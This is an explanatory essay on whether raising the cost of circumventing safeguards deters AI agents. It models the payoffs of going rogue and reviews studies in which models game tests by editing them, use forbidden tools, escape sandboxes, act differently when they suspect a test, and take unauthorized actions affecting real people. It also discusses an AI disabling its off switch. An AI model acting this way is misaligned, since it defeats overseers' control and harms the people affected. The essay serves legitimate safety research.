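Unlike a human misuser, an AI system usually has no money and doesn't get tired, so whether making a safeguard harder to bypass can stop the system depends on what, if anything, it loses by trying.

The most hopeful view treats the system as one more attacker that weighs costs. Let *G* be how much a successful circumvention would help the system's goal, where "goal" means whatever results its behavior tends to favor, such as a high score on a task. The attempt takes effort *E* and works with probability *p*. With probability *q* somebody detects it, and the system loses *L*. By the same reasoning as for human attackers, the system will try only if

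*pG* > *E* + *qL*

According to this threshold argument, an AI system will not try to get around a restriction that barely interferes with its goal, because even a modest cost outweighs the gain.

Suppose an AI agent writes a market report, which a program scores from 0 to 100. The agent is forbidden to open a certain file of sales data. Trying to open it takes time worth 3 points, and each try has a 50% chance of working and a 10% chance of setting off an alarm, which cuts the score to zero. The conflict between the task and the rule is small if public data are almost as good as the file, and large if the agent can hardly write the report without it.

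| | Small conflict | Large conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Score without the file | 90 | 10 |
| Score with the file | 92 | 90 |
| Expected gain, *pG* | 1 | 40 |
| Effort, *E* | 3 | 3 |
| Expected loss from detection, *qL* | 9.1 | 5 |
| Net effect of trying | −11.1 | +32 |

In the small conflict, the effort alone would deter the agent, but in the large one, the alarm would have to catch at least 74% of attempts. The agent also has less to lose in the large conflict, because an obedient report would score badly anyway.

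The developer can reduce the conflict instead of strengthening the alarm. If the agent got 70 points for stopping and reporting that it lacked the data, trying to open the file would be worth only 69. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues more broadly that some unintended preferences take little to satisfy, and that an AI system that already has what it wants gains less by disempowering its developers.

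### What does an attempt cost the system?

An AI agent may not bear the cost of an attack as a human attacker would, because it can run on someone else's computers at someone else's expense. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed $168 to break into AISI's hardest test network. That would be a real cost to a criminal, but in this case AISI paid it.

Effort deters a system only if it uses up something the goal depends on. Suppose an agent has eight hours for a task that takes two. It can spend the other six looking for a way around a restriction without lowering its score. If the task takes seven and a half hours, a three-hour search would make it miss the deadline. Tight limits on time and computation therefore make effort a deterrent, though they also make honest work harder. If effort were free in the small conflict above, trying would raise the expected score from 90 to 91, and only the alarm would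 deter the agent, though a detection rate slightly over 1% would still be enough to do so.

It is also unclear how much an AI system loses if it is caught. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organization Forethought, describes an AI with a goal its developers never intended, such as making paperclips. If the AI openly pursued that goal, its developers would modify it or shut it down. A failed rebellion would end the same way, so the AI has little to lose by trying. An agent that cares only about its current task can lose only that task. One with long-term goals would lose more by being shut down, but it might also gain much more by escaping control.

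### Is the gain bounded?

The agent in the example can't gain more than the points available, and most ordinary tasks have a similar limit. But a small gain may be enough if trying takes almost no effort. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI has to make one paperclip and takes over the world to be extra sure that it has succeeded. The added certainty is worth very little, but a powerful enough system could take over with so little effort that doing so would still be worthwhile.

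Some goals have no natural limit. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, would refuse any offer below half the universe. *Risk-Averse AIs* therefore proposes training AIs so that each additional dollar matters less to them than the one before. The suggested formula for the value of wealth *w* is

*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−*αw*)

where a higher *α* means more aversion to risk. This value never exceeds 1, however rich the AI gets. An AI that expects a rebellion to succeed with probability *p*, and expects the developer to keep a promise of payment with probability *r*, prefers to cooperate if the payment is more than

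(1/*α*) ln[*r*/(*r* − *p*)]

With *α* = 0.01, a 50% chance of a successful rebellion and a 51% chance of payment, the AI would require just under $394, or roughly 10 cents a day at a 10% discount rate. If it were 99% sure of payment, $70 would be enough. An AI one ten-thousandth as risk-averse would require about $3.9 million at a 51% chance of payment, which may still be affordable if the system does very valuable work.

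No payment is enough to deter an AI that thinks rebellion is at least as likely to succeed as the developer is to pay. An AI can also be too risk-averse. With *α* = 1, it would rather have a 99% chance of stealing $10 than a 51% chance of earning $394. Limiting what the AI can gain can therefore discourage risky attempts at a large prize without discouraging small, safe violations. The proposal also depends on whether developers can reliably train AIs to be risk-averse, and *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends starting by measuring how risk-averse current models are.

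### Searching for a way around, and sharing it

The threshold argument assumes that the system knows roughly what circumvention would cost, but often it can find out only by searching. Suppose a search costs 3 points and has a 10% chance of revealing an almost free way to open the file. In the large conflict, the search is worth 8 points on average, so the system gains on average by searching even though most searches fail. The argument still holds in the small conflict, where the search is worth only 0.2 points, less than it costs.

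But an agent doesn't always have to search for a way around a restriction. It may come across a password while doing its ordinary work, and then it knows that getting around the restriction would take almost no effort. A completed search has the same effect, because the agent can't recover that effort by obeying the restriction.

Copies of a system could also share the one-time effort of a search. Suppose finding a way to the file takes 30 points' worth of effort, but any copy can then use it with no further effort. One agent in the small conflict wouldn't spend 30 points to gain 2, but a thousand copies would gain 2,000 points between them from the same search.

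This is worthwhile only if the copy that does the searching cares about the other copies' scores, and *Risk-Averse AIs* allows for anything from equal concern to none. The copy also needs a way to share what it finds, such as shared notes, which the developer can monitor. But copies of the same model probably reason similarly, so if one finds an easy method, others may find it without any communication.

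Reusing a method of getting around safeguards makes detection more likely. If each use has a 1% chance of setting off an alarm, the chance that a thousand uses set off none is about 0.004%. One alarm may be enough for the developer to block the method for every copy of the system, though the first few uses may already have done the damage.

### How small chances add up

Even if small conflicts lead to nothing, a system that does millions of tasks will sometimes meet a large one. Let *p* now be the chance that it gets around a restriction during any one task. The chance that this happens at least once in *n* independent tasks is

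1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For *p* = 0.01%, or one task in 10,000, the results are as follows.

| Number of tasks | Chance of at least one circumvention |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

To keep the chance below 1% over a million tasks, *p* would have to be about one in 100 million. Nobody could confirm a rate that low by watching a few thousand tasks.

The tasks may not be independent, because every copy of the model shares the same flaws. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a flaw that makes it circumvent its safeguards in 1% of its tasks, and that without the flaw it never does. The average rate is still one in 10,000, but the chance of at least one circumvention in 10,000 tasks is only about 1%, compared with 63% if the tasks were independent. If the model does have the flaw, the developer should expect about 100 circumventions in those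 10,000 tasks.

How much this matters depends on which restriction the system gets around. A company can tolerate the system occasionally reading a sales file it isn't allowed to see, but even one escape could be too many if the system can't be stopped afterward.

### Why Yudkowsky wants no search at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that developers shouldn't build a system that looks for ways around its safeguards, however good the safeguards are. His fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) explains why accident rates are a poor guide to such a system. A program might accept about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs, of which 10¹⁰⁰ make it misbehave. At a billion random inputs a second, it would not receive a bad one before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program might find one on purpose.

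Yudkowsky sees the danger in the system's search for ways around its safeguards, whether or not the system is hostile. A circumvention rate measured on ordinary tasks is a little like a misbehavior rate measured on random inputs, and it may be almost no guide to what happens on tasks that give the system a reason to search.

In the dialogue, Yudkowsky also criticizes the habit of adding obstacles. A programmer who wants to protect a file of passwords might encrypt it, hide the key, then encrypt that key and hide another, until there are seven keys. An attacker who can read the encrypted file and the first keys has probably found a way to read the whole disk, so the other keys add little. A better design stores only a scrambled version of each password, which can confirm the password but can't easily reveal it. The passwords are then protected even if someone can read the disk. Yudkowsky still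 wants additional defenses, but only behind a main one that should work by itself.

Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* argues that if developers don't want an AI to use the internet, they should first ask how to build one that wouldn't try to do anything there even if it got access. They should then disconnect it anyway. (Arbital was a website that hosted many of Yudkowsky's writings on AI.) Similarly, a nuclear plant has a containment shell in case the core melts down, but its designers still try to prevent a meltdown rather than rely on the shell. If the AI tries to escape, something has already gone wrong, even if the attempt fails.

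Blocking each bad action as it appears may only lead an AI to switch to another. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make people happy and which plans to give them heroin. When its programmers penalize heroin, it switches to cocaine, and when they penalize every known drug, it starts designing a new one. This is displacement within a single system, and each new method may take little more effort than the one before.

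The problem arises only when a system searches for ways to achieve a result, the setting is too complicated for anyone to list all the alternatives, and nobody has managed to tell the system exactly what people value. Tic-tac-toe is simple enough that a programmer can forbid the center square and be sure that no other square is equivalent. A reader's comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives the historical example of Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that played a naval wargame and found new strategies close to its old ones after the rules changed.

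Arbital recommends listing what an AI may do rather than what it may not do. But the alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that an AI built to maximize one thing, with a few bad solutions ruled out, looks so doomed that reasonable developers are unlikely to build it.

It is also hard to build an AI that has no reason to resist its safeguards. An AI that has to fetch coffee can't do so if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch. If its designers reward it for shutting down when someone presses the switch, it may have a reason to influence whether anyone presses it. A general search for ways to get coffee can include a search for ways to stay switched on, and Arbital describes preventing this as a major open problem.

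### Would an AI look for flaws in its own checks?

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues that agents don't have to search every possible plan for the one with the highest rating, and thinks this is a poor model of a capable agent. An AI that did search this way would look for mistakes in whatever does the rating, because a plan that fools the rater gets a high score.

Turner's *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* describes a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. She could make him care about her opinion of his work, or about the work itself. A child who cares about her opinion benefits from learning how to fool her. One who cares about the work may consider only a few plans and make mistakes, but he gains nothing from deceiving himself about whether he has worked hard. In Turner's account, values guide an agent's search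 instead of being its target, so they don't have to withstand every possible trick. An agent that can reflect on its own thinking will also try to avoid situations that would corrupt its values.

One objection is that training might produce a slightly different child, who values difficulty for its own sake and enrolls in harder and harder courses until he fails. His mother doesn't get what she wanted, even though he isn't trying to fool anyone. If she forbids the hardest courses, he may look for a way around the rule. Turner's argument is therefore more convincing for an agent's own standards than for filters and sandboxes that other people impose on it. Whether an agent tests those filters and sandboxes depends on whether they keep it from reaching its goals.

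In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope (2023) doubts that security is the right model. Machine learning often tolerates changes that would ruin a secure system. For example, swapping nearby layers of a language model usually does little harm, while swapping the steps of a cryptographic protocol can make it useless or insecure.

Pope's main argument is that training a model's values usually involves no adversary. A computer defense that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. But if a training method gives an AI good values 99% of the time, the training process doesn't adapt to defeat it. Users do try to jailbreak chatbots, but Pope saw no sign that ChatGPT was trying to jailbreak itself.

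A 99% reliability figure can refer to models or to tasks. If each newly trained model independently has a 99% chance of having good values, the chance that at least one of ten is bad is about 10%. A model that behaves well in 99% of its tasks will almost certainly misbehave at least once in a thousand tasks. Pope means the first kind of reliability, but acknowledges that a model that turns out badly could become an adversary after training. Its safeguards would then face the kind of search Yudkowsky describes. A chatbot from 2023 is also weak evidence about agents that work for hours with access to real computer systems.

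### When do a system's options and motives favor going rogue?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the system's calculation in more detail in the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025). Carlsmith uses "going rogue" to mean seeking power, including money, computing resources or protection from modification, in ways the developers didn't intend. Going rogue is more serious than opening a forbidden file, but many of the same considerations apply.

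An agent can go rogue in this sense only if it acts on plans it can carry out and considers a rogue plan. It must also care about results far enough ahead to use the power it gains. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from breaking into more computers, but it probably doesn't have time.

Some agents that never consider a rogue plan would reject it if they did, like most employees, who never think about embezzlement. Others would carry it out, like a thief without a conscience who has never thought of robbing an elderly neighbor. Carlsmith finds it more worrying to rely on the second kind of agent not thinking of the plan, since a very intelligent AI would have to keep making a mistake by its own standards.

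If the agent does consider going rogue, the decision depends on its chance of success and on four attitudes. The first is its satisfaction with the best alternative, *S*. The others are its ambition for what success would bring, *A*, its inhibition about what it would have to do along the way, *I*, and its aversion to failure, *F*. In a simplified form, it goes rogue if

*pA* − *I* − (1 − *p*)*F* > *S*

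Carlsmith's example is an employee who could steal $10 million from her company but would then have to live on the run. She has about an even chance of getting away with it. Suppose success is worth 100 to her, failure would harm her by 80, her reluctance to lie and steal counts for 30 against trying, and her present job is worth 20. The expected value of stealing is then −20, which is less than the value of her job, so she stays honest. If poor security raises her chance of success to 90%, the expected value rises to 52 and she steals the money. To prevent this, the company could improve its security, or it could have hired someone whose reluctance was above 62.

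Carlsmith calls these two approaches option control and motivation control. Societies use both against crime, by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. Carlsmith thinks debates about AI have focused too much on the extremes of an AI that can be trusted with any amount of power and safeguards that hold against the worst possible motives.

If the employee is almost certain to succeed, her aversion to failure hardly matters. If she also has many ways to get the money, she can probably find one that doesn't violate her particular scruples, as in the heroin example. Her choice then depends only on whether *A* exceeds *S*. The same would be true of an AI that could easily take over the world, so a safeguard that made takeover only slightly harder would do little to deter it. Carlsmith thinks such an AI is disturbingly plausible if AI abilities improve very quickly, but far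 from certain, because other powerful AIs might help to restrain it. Developers might also block most routes to takeover by giving the AI several broad inhibitions, such as reluctance to deceive people or to do anything its operators would disapprove of.

### Cost as a second line of defense

Yudkowsky and Pope both want to avoid creating a hostile AI, and Turner cites the non-adversarial principle with approval. Pope differs from Yudkowsky mainly in thinking that a hostile AI is much easier to avoid. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith, 2025) argues that even an AI with alien motives can follow instructions safely in the situations that matter, which leaves more room for imperfect training.

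They also differ over what to do with a partly trusted system. Carlsmith would accept one with somewhat unreliable motives if its options were limited enough to make obedience the better choice. By Yudkowsky's standard, developers shouldn't plan to depend on those limits. The difference matters when an agent tries to leave its sandbox and fails. On a pure cost view, the safeguard worked, and the company can carry on if such attempts remain unlikely to succeed. For Yudkowsky, the attempt shows that an important assumption about the system was false, and its developers should find out which one before continuing.

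None of this is an argument against making safeguards harder to circumvent. Arbital recommends disconnecting a dangerous AI even if its designers believe it is safe. The designers also can't fully check that belief. Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* points out that nobody can safely and directly test whether an AI would reject a real opportunity to escape human control, because the test would have to give it one.

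Suppose there is a 5% chance that training leaves a model with a strong motive to get around its restrictions, and that safeguards would stop 90% of such models. The risk that a model has this motive and gets past the safeguards is then 0.5%, a tenth of what it would be without them. But the 90% has to apply to models that are trying to get out. A sandbox that has held through a million ordinary tasks may never have faced a serious attempt. Developers can instruct a model to break out and record how often it succeeds, although a model with a motive to hide its abilities might not try its hardest.

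## Do AI agents break restrictions less often when it is harder to do so?

In the few experiments that made a restriction harder to break, AI agents broke it less often. The threshold argument predicts this, but it would also happen if the agents kept trying and failed. Almost none of the experiments so far can distinguish between these two explanations.

### Hiding the answer

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had five models play Wordle, a game of finding a secret word in a limited number of guesses. The models could also look through a set of files, one of which contained the answer, and reading that file counted as cheating. The researchers hid the answer at six levels of difficulty, with 30 runs each, and cheating fell each time the answer became harder to find. Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 cheated in every run at the easiest level and never at the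 other five.

This apparent break-even point may instead reflect the difficulty of finding a well-hidden file. The models may have searched for it and failed, or never learned that it existed. Thirty runs without cheating are also compatible with a true cheating rate of almost 10%.

When three of the models played ten games in a row, they often took several games to start cheating. Once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again. This could be because using the file takes almost no effort once the model has found it, or because models tend to repeat what they did earlier in a conversation.

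Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, tested agents on 349 programming tasks from real software projects. They altered the automatic tests for each task so that the tests contradicted the written instructions. The agents' orders were to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so any program that passed had broken the rules. The researchers then varied the agents' access to the tests:

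- With full access, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 on 50% when the tests also contradicted each other. When the researchers had changed only one expected result, GPT-5 cheated on 76%.
- Read-only access reduced cheating, especially by Opus 4.1. More than 79% of the Claude models' cheating consisted of changing the tests, which they could no longer do. GPT-5 used a wider variety of methods.
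- Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but it also made agents worse at ordinary tasks. Read-only access mostly avoided that problem.

These rates count only successful cheating. An agent that tried to change a read-only test and failed would be counted the same as one that never tried. An agent that can't see the tests also doesn't know which wrong answer they require. So the results are good evidence that limiting access prevents cheating, but they don't show that it discourages agents from trying.

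The 2025 rates are probably too high for current models. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

### Deterred, unwilling or unable?

An agent that rarely breaks a restriction may be deterred by the effort, unwilling to break it even when that is easy, or unable to break it. The invented rates below show how an experiment could distinguish these explanations.

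| Reason for the low rate | Breaks an easy restriction | Breaks a hard restriction | Succeeds when told to break the hard one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | 40% | 2% | 95% |
| Unwillingness | 2% | 2% | 95% |
| Inability | 40% | 2% | 3% |

The rate for the hard restriction is 2% in every row, so the reason can't be determined from that rate alone. Comparing it with the rate for an easy restriction shows whether agents are unwilling, but distinguishing deterrence from inability also requires the last column, which neither of the experiments above includes.

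The reason for the low rate determines when the rate will rise. A deterred agent may break the restriction once a task gives it more to gain. An agent that lacks the skill may be replaced within months by a model that has it. An agent's unwillingness doesn't depend on what it could gain or how skilled it is, though further training could weaken it.

### Raising the cost of obeying

Several experiments leave the restriction as it is and make the permitted alternative worse. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave agents simulated jobs in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Each agent had two tools, either of which could supposedly complete the job. Its instructions explicitly forbade one and described the harm it would do. The permitted tool always returned an error, so only the forbidden one could finish the job. The agent then received up to 12 increasingly urgent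 messages pressing for results, for example by mentioning a deadline or a shrinking budget.

Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the forbidden tool in 79% of tasks, the highest rate of any model tested, and OpenAI's o3 had the lowest rate. All four models examined most closely chose the forbidden tool more often under high pressure than under none.

Pressure of this kind makes obeying worse for an agent, because an agent that sticks to the permitted tool fails at its job. Disobeying always took one call to a tool that needed no input. For an agent that weighs the two options, making obeying worse has the same effect as making disobeying better by the same amount. The result might therefore suggest that fewer models would have used the forbidden tool if it had been harder to use.

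Another result makes this inference doubtful. OpenAI's o4-mini chose the forbidden tool in 15.8% of tasks when its name sounded harmful and in 59.3% when the name sounded harmless. The tool did the same thing and came with the same warnings in both cases, so the difficulty and benefit of using it were the same.

The increase under pressure may also come partly from the model having more chances to choose the forbidden tool. A model with a constant 12% chance of choosing it in each of 12 rounds would do so at least once in 78% of tasks, even if the messages had no effect.

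*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) made tasks harder to complete honestly by adding steps, adding data or tightening budgets, without adding any messages of this kind. The available shortcuts stayed the same. Claude Opus 4.5 took a forbidden shortcut in 0% of the standard tasks and 1.2% of the harder ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to 1.8%.

Roth and colleagues also found that models cheated more on harder puzzles. Telling the models that they would be punished or replaced if they lost made little difference, and Claude and Gemini cheated slightly less after such threats. Models seem to respond more to how hard a task is to do honestly than to threats about failing.

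### Fines and audits

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) varied the penalty for breaking a rule. Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant and had to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. A regulation required a supplier with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400.

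In one condition, the instructions gave only the rule. In another, they added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. The table shows how often each model obeyed.

| Model | Rule alone | Rule with a small, unlikely fine |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% |
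| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 96% |
| Five other models | 100% | 100% |

Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centers, in which more parents collected their children late after the centers introduced a fine. The parents apparently treated the fine as a price. The paper says that information about penalties substantially reduced compliance in all 12 models, but compliance didn't change at all in five of them.

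Another explanation fits the threshold argument better. A model that sees only the rule may assume that breaking it has serious consequences. Learning that audits are rare and the fine is small would then lower the penalty it expects.

But some models also broke the rule when doing so was a poor financial choice. In another condition, the instructions said that certification was optional but that an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200. With that fine, the uncertified supplier costs more on average if the chance of an audit is above one in three. Gemini 3 Flash still chose a certified supplier only 18% of the time, while four other models always did.

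Few of these violations look like misunderstandings. There were more than 6,000 violations across all the experiments, and in 96% of them the model mentioned the rule in its stated reasoning.

A deterrent may have little effect if the agent has to work out the payoffs for itself. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models chose between truthful and misleading reports under different audit rules. When the researchers wrote the expected payoff next to each option, the models overwhelmingly picked the most profitable one. When the models had to calculate the payoffs from a description of the audits, they chose the truthful report much less often, even under a rule that made it the best choice.

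Penalties can also shape a model during training. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) compared rare, heavy penalties with frequent, light ones, keeping the average penalty the same. As audits rose from 2% to 20% of answers, the penalty fell from 50 to 5. With ten times as many audits, the trained model won 3.9 percentage points more of its comparisons. This resembles the view that the chance of punishment matters more than its size. But a model in training doesn't have to weigh the risk of an audit, because the penalties change the model itself. The result may instead arise because rare penalties are harder to learn from.

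Warnings reduce cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises, and cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the instructions listed the forbidden methods and threatened automatic failure. It is hard to say how much of the drop came from the threat, because the list alone might have caused much of it by making the rules clearer. Cheating rose in four models, and some cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's own infrastructure, which is a form of displacement.

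Telling agents that someone is watching can help even less. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), doing so reduced collusion only slightly and increased it in one condition.

A penalty also has to be something the agent counts as a loss. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society in which one agent, called Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and carried on. Anchor was told to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict. This is only one agent with unusual instructions, but it shows how a punishment that works on people can fail on an AI system.

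### Different models in the same weak sandbox

Anthropic's tests hold the restriction constant and compare models. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that puts agents in deliberately weakened sandboxes and gives them routine work that something outside the sandbox, such as a file or a password, would help them finish. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from Siren, which has more than 1,700 scenarios, and from a separate escape test with more than 1,800.

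| Model | Used outside material (escape test) | Misused outside material (Siren) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | – | 12.7% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 0.6–1.6% |

Misuse here means using the material in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed.

Mythos 5.2 used outside material much less than Mythos 5, but stronger sandboxes can't explain the difference because every model faced the same weak ones. The difference in the models' skill should have had the opposite effect. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that the new model is better at finding vulnerabilities, so getting out probably takes it less effort.

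Inability is also unlikely to explain why the newer models behaved better. They still reached outside in 21% to 32% of Siren scenarios. Each misused what it found in fewer than 8% of those cases, even assuming that the model with the most misuse reached outside least often. The difference between old and new models is therefore strong evidence of a change in disposition (what a model tends to do when it has the opportunity), unless the newer models behaved well because they suspected a test.

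Anthropic has not fully established what caused the improvement, according to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026). The company's researchers think training models to respect boundaries may have helped.

Changing the instructions also had a large effect. Describing the sandbox and listing its rules made models 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside it. Removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine or told it to search thoroughly lowered the rate by 23 to 26 percentage points in five of the six models. Removing deadlines and warnings about costs changed the rate by at most six points.

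None of these changes made the sandbox harder to leave, so agents may often have reached outside it because they misunderstood what the task allowed. A tool for reporting problems lowered the rate of reaching outside by 7 to 33 points, perhaps because it gave agents a useful alternative to breaking out or giving up.

### Do models behave better because they suspect a test?

A model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested than it would in ordinary use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured this with a task that tempted models to cheat, adding one line to tell them that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work covers a single task, and the author describes it as very tentative.

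Under the threshold argument, a model that behaves well because it expects someone to check is deterred, and it may behave worse when it thinks nobody will. But the extra line could also have made clear what the testers wanted, in which case the model followed its instructions better.

Models often suspect that they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that in Anthropic's behavioral audits, this belief appeared to influence a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic published almost nothing about whether this made the models behave better or worse, or by how much.

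These figures suggest that suspicion doesn't fully explain the Siren results. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 acted on suspicion about equally often, yet Mythos 5.1 misused outside material more than seven times as often. The comparison is imperfect because the audits used different scenarios from Siren.

Experts disagree about whether AI agents break restrictions less often when it is harder to do so. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs of an AISI cyber test. Newer models behaved better. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A model that suspects it is being tested could also behave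 worse, if it mistakes real people for part of a simulation.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies the cost of breaking a restriction while keeping everything else the same. An experiment that did so would need several features:

1. The agent knows from the start that a forbidden route exists and what using it would take, so that a harder route isn't also harder to find.
2. The effort uses up something the agent needs. For example, the forbidden route might take 1%, 10% or 50% of the time available for the task.
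3. The researchers vary the chance of detection separately, and tell the agent what it is.
4. Other copies of the model receive orders to use the forbidden route, which shows whether they can do so at each level of effort.
5. Some runs include a statement that the task is a test, and others don't.

The experiment would also have to be large, because current models rarely break restrictions. Detecting a fall in the violation rate from 4% to 2% with 80% reliability takes about 1,100 runs at each setting. Five levels of effort and three probabilities of detection make 15 settings, or about 17,000 runs for one model, not counting the runs for the last two items on the list. If each run cost $1, those 17,000 runs would cost about $17,000, which any large AI company could afford.
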